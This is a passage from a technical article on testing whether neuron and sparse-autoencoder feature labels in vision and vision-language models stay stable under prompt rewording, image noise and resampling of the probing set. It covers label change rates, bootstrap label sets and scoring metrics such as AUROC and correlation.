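GPT-4o then wrote an explanation from five samples in which the active parts were highlighted. To score the explanation, the researchers used it to predict activations and correlated the predictions with the real ones. One system made the image predictions by marking the regions that fitted the explanation, and GPT-4o made the text predictions. The average correlation was 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multi-modal ones. A correlation of 0.160 accounts for less than 3% of the variance. The image predictions were only 0 or 1, so even a correct explanation could not score perfectly. But for visual neurons, explanations written from randomly chosen samples scored 0.140, almost as high as those written from the top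 samples. Before running a perturbation test on one of these explanations, researchers should check that it predicts activations on unaltered inputs.

The labels also depend on the kind of text in the probing set. One text neuron was consistently active on the first word of each sentence, so asking for a bulleted list could change its activations even if the subject stayed the same. If a prompt asks for a one-word answer instead of a description, a multi-modal neuron has fewer text tokens to respond to and might be labeled visual.

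### Which activations a prompt can change

With the image fixed, changing the prompt can affect only some activations. The input is usually ordered as a system prompt (general instructions), then the image, then the question, according to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025). The language model uses causal attention, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) points out that image tokens placed before the text therefore cannot draw on that text.

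| Where the tester records the activation | Changed text before the image | Changed text after the image |
|---|---|---|
| Separate image encoder | No effect | No effect |
| Language layers, image tokens | Possible effect | No effect |
| Language layers, later text tokens | Possible effect | Possible effect |

The cells without an effect also serve as a check on the code. If rewording a question that follows the image changes the activations on image tokens by more than rounding error, something else has changed too. This check does not apply to models that let image tokens attend to later text.

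*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports measurements of the middle row. It compares the image tokens' internal vectors at layer 18 with and without a prompt, using cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.91 with the question after the image and 0.86 with the question first, where it fell as low as 0.62 in places. Repeating the question after the image made no further difference to the image tokens, because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting them. For the same reason, a question placed after the image can't explain why the similarity was 0.91 rather than 1. That difference presumably comes from other text ahead of the image, such as the system prompt. A tester who rewords the question but also switches to another chat format may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of the format.

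Image representations shift depending on what the model is asked to do. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 prompts followed by pictures of coloured shapes. A linear classifier could predict from an object's image tokens whether the model had been asked about that object. The classifier stayed at chance when the prompt was empty, only described the objects, or described objects that were not in the picture. In a second experiment, prompts to focus on shape or colour strengthened the directions that represent each object's shape or colour, respectively. Prompts that picked out one object had almost no effect on directions for colours and shapes missing from the picture.

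Song and colleagues studied directions in the model's activations rather than single neurons, but a neuron for "red" could easily behave the same way. If its activation drops when the prompt changes from a question about colour to one about shape, the model may just be doing a different task. The drop would count against the claim that the neuron responds to red equally under all prompts, but most people intend a weaker claim than that. A fair test of wording keeps the request the same, for example by replacing "How many red shapes are there?" with "What is the count of red shapes?"

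Rewording of this kind may matter less than the brittleness of CLIP's text encoder suggests. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the internal vectors of text tokens to test whether a model's answers followed information in the image tokens or in the text tokens. The dominant route stayed the same in every task across four additional wordings of each prompt. However, individual neurons could still change substantially while the route stays the same.

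### Crossing image changes with prompt changes

Testing pictures and prompts separately can miss a failure that appears only when both change. Suppose a neuron in a generative model has these mean activations on sailboat pictures:

| | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Noisy pictures | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Noise alone leaves 75% of the activation, and rewording alone leaves 90%. If the two acted independently, together they would leave 67.5%, an activation of 2.7. The actual activation is 1.0. Perhaps the original wording helps the model detect the boat in the noise and the new wording does not.

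A crossed design runs every version of each picture with every version of the prompt. With 30 sailboat pictures, three image versions and five prompts, that makes 450 runs. The comparison pictures need the same combinations, because a prompt that contains the word "sailboat" may raise the activation for pictures of kitchens too. The mean activation would then rise because of the prompt, whatever the pictures show.

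The five prompts could be the original, two that change only the format (a line break, a missing question mark), and two that reword the request. A sixth prompt with a different request would show how much the neuron's activation can change when the meaning changes. Prompts placed before the image should have about the same number of tokens, because a longer prompt also moves the image to a later position.

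For each run, it helps to record the maximum activation over the image tokens and the activation on the last token of the prompt. The maximum over the whole sequence is a poor choice because a reworded prompt may produce a longer answer, which gives more chances of a high value. To study activations on the answer's tokens, the tester can feed the model the same answer in every run.

### SAE features in text models

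The most systematic study of how small text edits affect SAE features concerns language models that take no images. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, define robustness by two optimisation problems. One looks for the edit that changes the features most while changing at most a set number of tokens:

maximise d(z, z′) subject to edit distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

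Here x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, and z and z′ are their SAE features. The distance d is the share of the k most active features that the two texts do not have in common. The other problem is to find a very different text with nearly the same features. An SAE is robust if both searches largely fail.

Li and colleagues applied the search to SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, using short texts such as news headlines and film reviews. The search could replace one token or add one at the end. One optimised token typically left only 20% to 30% of the top features in place. When the goal was to match the features of an unrelated text, the search could nearly double the overlap with them. It could also switch on or off more than 60% of the individual features the researchers had selected, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off.

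These figures do not all count against the interpretations. The definition assumes that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, but replacing "sailboat" with "tractor" is also a one-token edit, and a sailboat feature should switch off. Li and colleagues did check that the models' own activations still revealed the general topic, such as whether a headline was about business, and the share of missed cases rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. But this check is too coarse to detect whether an edit removed a specific object such as a sailboat.

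A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to changing the text without changing its meaning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the top features stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE. None of the selected single features switched on or off.

The two results are compatible, because features near the bottom of the top k can be replaced while the strongest ones remain. The selected features were also the five most active or the five least active, which are the hardest to switch on or off. Counting only switches also misses changes in strength, so a feature that lost half its activation would still count as on. For SAE features in image-text models, the experiment is a reason to report both the strength of each labelled feature and the overlap of the whole set, since the overlap can drop by a third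 while the feature of interest stays on.

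## Testing whether the assigned label changes

The tests so far hold a neuron's label fixed and measure the neuron's activations on perturbed inputs. A tester can instead perturb the whole probing set, run the labelling method again and compare the new labels with the old ones. The share of neurons whose label differs is the label change rate. This test covers a layer of several hundred neurons at once and doesn't need separate pictures for each concept. Its weakness is that it doesn't show whether a label changed because of the neuron, the labelling method, or the rule for deciding when two labels differ.

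Srivastava and colleagues carried out the founding study in 2023. They tested vision-only networks, so their percentages don't apply to CLIP, but their experimental design works for any model whose neurons have labels.

### The labelling pipeline

Srivastava and colleagues describe Network Dissection and MILAN as two versions of one procedure:

1. Run the probing set through the network and find the neuron's activation threshold.
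2. Mark the regions of each picture where the activation reaches the threshold.
3. Score the candidate labels against the marked pictures and assign the one with the highest score.

The two methods differ mainly in step 3. Network Dissection ranks concepts by pixel overlap, while MILAN re-ranks 50 candidate descriptions of the neuron's top 15 pictures. According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the score of a description d for a set of marked pictures E is

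log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term is the penalty for phrases that would suit almost any neuron.

Srivastava and colleagues perturbed the probing set by adding Gaussian noise to the pictures, then repeated all three steps. They used 63,296 pictures with labelled pixels for Network Dissection and 36,500 photographs of scenes for MILAN. Noise doesn't move anything in a picture, so the pixel labels stay valid, but a tester who crops or shifts the pictures has to transform the labels in the same way.

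The rule for counting a label as changed also depended on the method. For Network Dissection, any different concept counted as a change. MILAN's labels are phrases, which can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so Srivastava and colleagues compared them using BERTScore. This measure matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their vectors in a language model, and identical texts score 1. A MILAN label counted as changed if the old and new descriptions scored 0.642 or less.

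### What noise did to the labels

The main results are for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, an older network, in a version trained to classify scenes. The layer has 512 neurons, and the published percentages convert exactly to neuron counts.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Network Dissection labels changed | MILAN labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% (4 neurons) | 18% (94) |
| 0.02 | 6% (31) | 29% (147) |
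| 0.03 | 10% (53) | 36% (184) |
| 0.04 | 13% (69) | 38% (196) |
| 0.05 | 18% (90) | 42% (214) |

Srivastava and colleagues state in their abstract that noise of 0.02 can change the concepts of "up to 28% neurons". This is the figure people usually quote, and it is MILAN's result (more precisely, 28.7%). Network Dissection's result at the same noise level is less than a quarter as large.

Both methods labelled the same 512 neurons in the same network. At a noise level of 0.01, four of Network Dissection's labels changed and 94 of MILAN's did, so most of MILAN's changes cannot be due to the neurons alone. The methods used different probing sets and different rules for counting a label as changed, and noise can also affect them in different ways. Network Dissection's pixel labels come from people and stay the same when noise is added, so a neuron's label can change only if its activation maps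 change. MILAN's captioning model describes the noisy pictures themselves, so its description may change even if the same fifteen pictures are selected for the neuron.

A tester can separate these two effects by ranking the pictures on their noisy activations but giving the captioning model the clean copies. Any label that still changes does so because the neuron's activations changed. For CLIP-Dissect, the tester can likewise compute the word scores on clean pictures and the neuron's activations on noisy ones. This is especially useful when the neuron is part of a CLIP model, because the noise would otherwise affect both the neuron and the scorer.

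Labels changed more often in deeper layers. With Network Dissection and noise of 0.05, the rate was 0.8% in the last layer of VGG16's third block, 6% in the fourth and 18% in the fifth, while no label changed in the early layers tested. The noise may disturb deep activations more, or the cause may be that deep neurons tend to get object labels, which have more close competitors than the colours and textures typical of early layers. The change rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

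The pattern is weaker for MILAN. At the same noise level, the average similarity between old and new descriptions fell to 0.84 in the first block and 0.74 in the fifth. If early neurons are as stable as Network Dissection's results suggest, much of the drop in the first block probably comes from MILAN's own variability.

The share of labels that change also depends on the kind of noise. At a level of 0.05, Gaussian noise changed 18% of Network Dissection's labels in the last layer, uniform noise 22%, and Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, 42%. A test with only Gaussian noise would therefore have missed more than half of the changes that Bernoulli noise caused. Adding Gaussian noise of 0.05 to only a fifth of the pictures changed 4% of Network Dissection's labels and 16% of MILAN's. With optimised perturbations of at most 0.016, the researchers could give about half of the tested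 neurons in the last layer a false label of their choice.

### When two labels count as different

Srivastava and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.642 using 500 random pairs of clean and perturbed descriptions. They judged by hand whether the two descriptions in each pair had the same meaning, then picked the score at which false positives equalled false negatives. These errors cancel out, so the overall change rate for those 500 pairs is right even though some individual verdicts are wrong. However, the errors may not cancel for a different mix of pairs. At a noise level where few descriptions really change, there are more harmless rewordings to flag by mistake and fewer real changes to miss, so the cut-off will tend to overstate the change rate.

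Some of their published examples show the kind of error that remains.

| Clean description | Perturbed description | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle windows | car windows | 0.942 | same |
| doors | wall | 0.858 | same |
| the top of round objects | circular shaped objects | 0.659 | same |
| blue areas in pictures | blue skies | 0.552 | changed |
| plants | green grass | 0.49 | changed |
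| vertical lines | fencing | 0.327 | changed |

The pair "door" and "wall" scores far above the cut-off, even though the words name different things. "Vertical lines" and "fencing" could easily describe the same fifteen pictures, but that pair has the lowest score in the table.

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, three people described each neuron's top pictures, and the average BERTScore between their descriptions was 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. If the two studies scaled the score the same way, as their low values suggest, replacing one person with another would also usually count as a changed label under this test.

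The 0.642 cut-off isn't suitable for other versions of BERTScore either. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied descriptions of SAE features in two language models. With its version of the score, descriptions of the same feature written from different collections of text averaged 0.83 to 0.84. Hardly any of those descriptions would count as changed under a 0.642 cut-off, whatever their content.

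Network Dissection's rule has the opposite problem because it ignores meaning. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used Network Dissection to label the same neurons with two probing sets. One neuron's label changed from "autobus" to "bus", and two others changed from "plant" to "potted-plant". A rule that treats every different word as a change would count three changes, though no reader would interpret the neurons differently.

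### Why a label can change when the neuron hardly does

A neuron's label is the concept with the highest overlap score, and the next concept may score almost as high. Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 units of area across the probing set. Pixels labelled "sailboat" cover 1,300 units, of which 300 lie inside the marked regions. The overlap score is the shared area divided by the total area the two cover, or 300 / (1,000 + 1,300 − 300) = 0.150. Pixels labelled "ship" cover 1,296 units and share 296, which gives 0.148, so the neuron's label is "sailboat".

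Now noise shifts the marked regions slightly, and the labels of 2 of the 1,000 units change from "sailboat" to "ship". The total stays at 1,000 units because the threshold is a percentile.

| Concept | Labelled area | Shared area, clean | Score, clean | Shared area, noisy | Score, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sailboat | 1,300 | 300 | 0.1500 | 298 | 0.1489 |
| ship | 1,296 | 296 | 0.1480 | 298 | 0.1491 |

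The label is now "ship", even though 99.8% of the marked area has not moved. If the runner-up had covered 1,300 units and shared only 150 of them, for a score of 0.070, the label would not have changed until more than 75 units had moved. So noise can affect two neurons in exactly the same way but change the label of only the one with a close runner-up.

Scores this low are normal for Network Dissection. In the VGG16 study, a "bus" neuron had an overlap of 0.15 and a "pot" neuron 0.07. The study's percentages are shares of all 512 neurons, so they apparently include neurons below the 0.04 detector threshold, whose labels mean little even on clean pictures. As with edits to the word list, a small gap between the best two scores is a warning sign, so a tester should report the change rate separately for neurons whose best score is well above the second.

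MILAN has near-ties too, since it ranks 50 descriptions that all have a high probability under its captioning model. It also relies on only 15 pictures, so replacing one or two of them changes a noticeable part of the evidence.

### How often labels change without noise

A change rate of 18% is hard to judge without knowing how often the labels would change if the researchers had collected a different set of similar pictures. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) provide a way to estimate this in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two of them also co-authored the noise study.

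They use the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. From a probing set of N pictures, they draw N at random with replacement. Some pictures appear several times and others not at all, so each resample contains about 63% of the original pictures. They label the neuron from the resample, repeat this 100 times and count how often they get each label. Then they build a set of labels, starting with the most frequent and adding the next until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

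If "sailboat" wins 56 runs, "ship" 41 and "boat" 3, the set is {sailboat, ship}, because these two account for 97 runs. The full probing set would have given only the label "sailboat", with no sign that "ship" was almost as good.

Yan and colleagues applied this method to three vision-only networks. The table shows the average number of runs that produced the most frequent label and the number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

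| Network | Network Dissection: runs won | Labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: runs won | Labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

When Network Dissection was run on ResNet-50 with a third of the pictures left out, about one run in five gave a label other than the neuron's most frequent one, even though the remaining pictures were unchanged. That is a higher rate than in VGG16, where noise of 0.05 changed 18% of labels. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ and leaving out a third of the pictures may be a bigger disturbance than light noise. But it shows that many of the label changes in the published noise results could come from labels that were already unstable.

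Network Dissection was the more stable method on two of the networks and by far the less stable on the third. A tester therefore has to measure a baseline for the same network, labelling method and probing set, and can't use one from another study.

Relabelling takes little compute because the activations stay the same and only the matching step has to run again. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base with about 1,200 candidate concepts, computing the activations took 212 seconds and all 100 relabellings took 65 seconds. With a list of 20,000 words, the relabellings took 349 seconds, longer than computing the activations.

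### What the bootstrap guarantees

Yan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. They define the right label as the candidate that would have the highest similarity to the neuron if measured on all possible pictures of the relevant kind. The bound requires that the right label be among the candidates and that its true similarity exceed that of every other candidate by at least some margin Δ.

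The margin Δ limits how often a single run can assign the wrong label. If every candidate's measured similarity is within Δ/2 of its true value, the right label's similarity drops by at most Δ/2 and no rival's rises by more than Δ/2, so the right label still has the highest similarity. A run can therefore fail only if some measurement is off by more than Δ/2. Let p be an upper bound on the probability of such an error.

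For overlap scores, p depends on the margin, the number of candidates |C| and the number n of pictures that either show the concept or activate the neuron. Solving the formula of Yan and colleagues for n gives

n = 2 ln(2|C| / p) / Δ²

With 1,198 candidates and p = 0.05, a margin of 0.05 requires about 8,600 such pictures. For the near-tie between 0.150 and 0.148, the margin is 0.002 and the requirement rises to 5.4 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because the calculation is worst-case and treats each picture as one yes-or-no observation, whereas Network Dissection counts pixels. Still, the guarantee is practically useless for near-ties, where testers would most want it.

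The remaining step is to go from one run to 100. Suppose the right label is not in the set. The labels in the set won at least 95 runs, so all those runs were wrong. The set can therefore miss the right label only if at least 95 of the 100 runs fail. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability at most p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution at worst, and

P(right label in set) ≥ Σ C(100, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 94

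where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of 100. In general, the sum runs up to one less than the number of runs that the set has to cover.

Yan and colleagues print two other versions of the formula. Both stop the sum at 4 instead of 94 when the set covers 95 runs, and the appendix version also swaps p and 1 − p. The three formulas give very different values.

| p | Derived above | Main text | Appendix |
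|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.999 | 0.436 | below 0.001 |
| 0.10 | above 0.999 | 0.024 | below 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.942 | below 0.001 | 0.024 |
| 0.95 | 0.384 | below 0.001 | 0.436 |

The main-text version is true but much weaker than necessary, and it weakens as the runs agree more. If all 100 runs give the same label, its sum has no terms, so it guarantees nothing. The appendix version can't be right, because its guarantee improves as the individual runs get worse.

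The derived bound assumes independent runs, as one would get from 100 newly collected probing sets. Under that assumption, the set of labels contains the right one with a probability of 94% even if each run is wrong 90% of the time, because the set must include any label assigned in at least six runs. But the 100 resamples all come from the same probing set and share its peculiarities. If it happens to contain unusually many ships, nearly all the resamples will too. The set of labels is therefore best read as a description of how much the label varies, and covering 95 runs does not give 95% confidence.

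Resampling also can't add kinds of pictures that the probing set lacks. When Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced one collection of labelled photographs with another, 60 of 123 neurons in a scene classifier got very different labels. One went from "pool-table" to "horse". The collections differed in content; for example, dogs appeared in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% of those in the other. A bootstrap within either collection would not have revealed that the labels depended on which collection was used.

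### Combining noise and resampling

Subtracting the resampling rate from the noise rate would be a mistake. The noise test uses the same pictures before and after, so its result doesn't contain the variation that comes from drawing new ones, and the difference could even be negative. The comparison has to be made neuron by neuron:

1. Resample the clean probing set 100 times, label the neuron each time, and keep the set of labels that covers 95 runs.
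2. Add noise to all the pictures and label the neuron again.
3. Count a change only if the new label is outside the clean set and is not a near-synonym of any label in it.

Four invented neurons show what difference this makes.

| Neuron | Labels in 100 clean runs | Label with noise | Different word? | Counted as a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sailboat 56, ship 41, boat 3 | ship | Yes | No |
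| B | sailboat 97, ship 3 | curtain | Yes | Yes |
| C | bus 98, truck 2 | autobus | Yes | No |
| D | tent 30, awning 25, sign 22, kite 18, flag 5 | kite | Yes | No |

The rate of change is 100% under the usual rule, since all four labels changed, but 25% under the combined rule. Only neuron B had a label that was stable on clean pictures and that noise replaced with one that means something different. Noise gave neuron A a label that it would often have got from another draw of clean pictures, and it gave neuron C another word for the same thing.

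A single label from the noisy pictures still depends partly on chance. A more informative test relabels the neuron from 100 resamples of the noisy pictures, using the same draws as for the clean ones, and counts how many labels fall outside the set of labels from the clean pictures. A second batch of 100 clean resamples shows how many fall outside that set without noise. If 30 noisy runs and 6 clean runs do, noise accounts for about 24 of the 100.

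The tester needs to decide how to treat near-synonyms before seeing the results. "Bus" and "autobus" can easily be counted as the same label. It makes sense to count cases like "boat" for "sailboat" separately, since the new label is true but less specific. Harder cases are common. Yan and colleagues got the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" for one ResNet-50 neuron, depending on the size of the probing set. Two people who don't know which label came from the noisy pictures can judge these pairs.

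When labels are whole phrases, a tester can set the cut-off by measuring how similar paraphrases are. Van der Ben and colleagues had a language model reword each description without changing its meaning. They also generated new descriptions from five random draws of ten example texts. The average BERTScore was 0.92 between paraphrases and 0.86 to 0.87 between descriptions from different draws. Drawing new examples therefore changed the descriptions more than rewording did, which suggests that some of them changed in meaning too. Scores between descriptions of different neurons would provide the low end of the scale.

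Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeated draws as the default stability check because they require few resources and often reveal the most variation. They also found that a description can stay stable while the evidence for it varies. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the correlation between the activations predicted from the description and the real ones ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A tester should therefore report both whether the label changed and its similarity score before and after the perturbation.

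The combined rule will rarely fail a neuron like D, whose label varies so much on clean pictures that the clean set already contains almost any label the noise produces. Such neurons should not count as stable. The tester can calculate the change rate only for neurons whose clean set contains a single label or a group of near-synonyms, and state how many neurons this excludes. That would probably be most neurons with Network Dissection on ConvNeXt-Base, where the most frequent label was assigned in only 28% of the runs on average.

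## Scoring the test and setting the comparisons

Whether a neuron passes the test can depend on how the tester scores its activations on clean and perturbed pictures. For example, two invented neurons, both labeled "sailboat", have the same activations on six clean pictures, but noise changes their activations differently.

| Pictures | Clean, both neurons | Noisy, dimmed neuron | Noisy, flooded neuron |
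|---|---|---|---|
| Three sailboats | 5, 4, 3 | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Three other things | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |

Noise halves every activation of the dimmed neuron. It leaves the flooded neuron's activations on sailboats unchanged, but raises its mean activation on other pictures from 1 to 4, the same as its mean on sailboats. A test of whether a neuron still picks out sailboats should keep the dimmed neuron and reject the flooded one.

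### What each score measures

The table shows how the two neurons do on the scores that researchers use or could use.

| Score | No change | Dimmed neuron | Flooded neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUROC on noisy pictures | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean–noisy correlation, sailboats only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean–noisy correlation, all pictures | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Firing-rate score | 100 | 0 | 100 |
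| Normalised variance | 0 | 0.52 | 1.05 |

The activation ratio compares noisy sailboat images only with clean ones, so it can't detect flooding. It also stops making sense when the clean mean is close to zero or negative, which can happen with transformer neurons because their activation function lets through small negative values.

AUROC compares every noisy sailboat with every noisy picture of something else:

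AUROC = (pairs in which the sailboat is higher + ½ × ties) / (sailboats × other pictures)

For the flooded neuron, the sailboat is higher in three of the nine pairs and ties in three. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 4.5 / 9 = 0.5. The sailboat pictures and the pictures of other things both have to be noisy. If the tester compared the dimmed neuron's activations on noisy sailboats with its activations on clean pictures of other things, the AUROC would be 0.83, and the neuron would seem to have become worse at telling sailboats from other things.

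AUROC ignores the size of the activations, so it does not capture the weaker signal that later layers get from the dimmed neuron. Like Bocini's selectivity score, it also has a ceiling, so a neuron with very good separation on clean inputs can lose much of it before AUROC drops noticeably.

A tester can also correlate each picture's clean activation with its noisy one. The correlation doesn't change if noise multiplies all activations by a positive constant or adds a constant to them. It depends heavily on which pictures the tester includes. With sailboats alone, both neurons have a correlation of 1. A neuron can also score poorly because of changes that are irrelevant to its label. If noise changed the sailboats' activations from 5, 4, 3 to 3, 4, 5, the correlation among them would be −1, yet the neuron would separate sailboats from other things as well as before.

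The firing-rate score comes from Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They gave each neuron a threshold that it exceeds ("fires") on 1% of random inputs, picked inputs that activate it almost maximally, and transformed them, for example by shifting or rotating them. The score is

S = L / G

where L is the share of transformed inputs on which the neuron still fires and G is its firing rate on random inputs. With G at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100. The division by G is there to stop a neuron that is always active from scoring well.

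This safeguard doesn't work for the flooded neuron. Suppose the six pictures stand for a large collection in which 1% show sailboats, so a threshold of 2.9 gives the required firing rate. All the noisy sailboats exceed it, so the neuron scores 100. Every other noisy picture exceeds it too, but this doesn't affect G, which is measured on clean pictures. The dimmed neuron scores 0, because its highest noisy activation is 2.5. The score therefore ranks the two neurons in the wrong order for a test of discrimination. Measuring G on noisy pictures with the same threshold would correct only the flooded neuron's score, lowering it to 1 because the neuron fires on all of them. The dimmed neuron would need a new threshold, set on noisy pictures.

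Firing-rate scores are also hard to compare between tests. Goodfellow and colleagues measured tolerance to shifts in one layer of a convolutional network and got a score of 68.7 with artificial stripe patterns but 15.2 with natural video.

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, object that nothing justifies the 1% threshold and that the idea of firing fits modern networks poorly because their activations are continuous. Their alternative, the normalised variance, needs no threshold. It is the variance in activation between versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures, divided by the variance between pictures within the same version, averaged over versions. Zero means perfect invariance, and they treat values below 1 as approximately invariant.

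By that rule, the dimmed neuron passes and the flooded one narrowly fails. But the measure doesn't use the label, so its agreement with AUROC is partly coincidence. If noise added 3 to all six activations, the neuron would clearly fail, with a normalised variance of 1.29, even though the pictures would stay in the same order.

Measures that ignore the label can also mistake inactivity for invariance, which matters most for neurons that are rarely active. A neuron with zero activation on an image of a kitchen before and after the change looks invariant, but this is little evidence of how it responds to sailboats. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) therefore uses only images that activate the neuron and measures how much its activity changes when the image is transformed.

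AUROC on perturbed pictures is the best main score for whether a neuron still picks out its concept. It should appear alongside two activation ratios, one for the concept pictures and one for the others. Together, the three numbers distinguish a neuron that responds more weakly to its concept from one that starts responding strongly to other pictures too.

### Whether a score notices a wrong label

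A score that detects damage from noise may still miss a label that was wrong from the start. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for this. The missing labels test randomly removes the concept label from half of the inputs that have it, which simulates a label that is too narrow ("black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats). The extra labels test adds the label to random other inputs until it is twice as common, which simulates a label that is too broad ("animal" for a dog neuron). A sound score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

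| Score | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| AUROC as defined here | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference between mean activations | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Share of top images that show the concept | 99% | 0% | Fail |

These percentages come from real neurons in vision and language models. The last row gives the score used in most hand labelling from a neuron's top images.

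A short calculation explains why AUROC fails. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every sailboat and 0 on everything else, and a share p of all pictures show sailboats. After the tester removes half the labels, the comparison group contains some unlabelled sailboats, which tie with the labelled ones. The AUROC becomes

1 − ½ × (p/2) / (1 − p/2)

If 1% of pictures show sailboats, removing half the sailboat labels lowers the AUROC only from 1 to 0.9975. The correlation between the activation and the label (1 for sailboats, 0 for other pictures) falls from 1 to 0.71. If half the pictures show sailboats, the AUROC drops to 0.83, which is easy to notice. Oikarinen and colleagues also trace most failures to rare concepts.

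A perturbation test largely avoids this problem if it uses equal numbers of concept and comparison pictures and the comparison pictures include near misses such as motorboats. Reporting the correlation with the label as well takes no extra work. For the dimmed neuron, this correlation is 0.88 before and after noise, and for the flooded one it falls from 0.88 to 0. Unlike AUROC, the correlation depends on the proportion of concept pictures, which is another reason to remove the clean originals of any pictures that fail the human recognition check.

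Correlation also did best in a second experiment, which used neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and AUROC 0.76. Cosine similarity is still a risky choice here, because noise can add a constant to every activation, which changes the score.

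How the tester samples pictures can also change the result. Correlation passed both checks on a full set of inputs, but it failed the extra labels test when half of the inputs came from the 0.2% that most activated the neuron and half were random. Testers often sample this way to save computation.

### Comparisons the test needs

A drop in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.90 could come from the neuron, the layer, the model or the pictures. To tell these apart, a tester needs more than the perturbed concept pictures:

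- The same perturbation on pictures without the concept, at the same severity and with the same preprocessing. AUROC needs these pictures anyway.
- Control neurons from the same layer, with other labels but similar activation levels and a similar clean AUROC, each tested on pictures of its own concept. If they fall just as far, the weakness belongs to the layer.
- Random directions in the same layer, and neurons from a copy of the network with random weights.
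- The model's own response to the same pictures.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) provides some precedent for control neurons. It ranks neurons by their importance for each class and compares how much an attack changes the important and unimportant ones. It uses the average change rather than the largest because a few unusual images can determine the largest.

The cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings is one measure of the model's own response. A more useful one treats CLIP's similarity to the phrase "a photo of a sailboat" like another neuron and computes its AUROC on the same pictures, which gives a value directly comparable to the neuron's. If the neuron's AUROC falls to 0.80 and the similarity's stays at 0.98, the perturbed pictures still contain enough evidence for CLIP to recognise a sailboat. Using CLIP is fine here because the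 comparison doesn't decide which pictures to keep.

### Why a random baseline matters

Random directions can be stable. If noise lowers every activation in a layer by 10%, any weighted sum of those activations also falls by 10%, so even a meaningless direction has an activation ratio of 0.9. A neuron with the same ratio is no more stable than that direction.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs with random components score on other measures, mainly using SAEs for language models. In one baseline, they started the decoder's directions at random and let training move them only slightly, to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting point. Another language model then described each feature and predicted which texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 88% of the time for the nearly random features and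 90% for fully trained ones. In a stricter baseline with a random, frozen encoder, about 30% of the features still scored above 70%.

The same paper makes a smaller comparison on CLIP. The researchers took trained SAEs from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 and built copies with random weights. For features active less than 0.1% of the time, they looked at ImageNet pictures from the top, middle and lower parts of each feature's activation range. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the researchers write that the difference from the random SAEs "is not always sharp".

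The researchers judged the CLIP features by eye and computed no score, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the trained features are than random ones. It does show that coherent-looking top images are weak evidence of a learned concept. The researchers also didn't perturb any pictures, so we don't know from this work whether trained features in CLIP survive noise better than random ones.

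A fair random baseline needs the same treatment as the real neurons. The tester should run the labelling method on each random direction, collect pictures for its label, and then perturb those pictures. With 20,000 candidate words, many random directions will get a label that fits passably, so testing them all on a single concept, such as sailboats, would make the baseline too easy to beat.

### Resampling photographs, not copies

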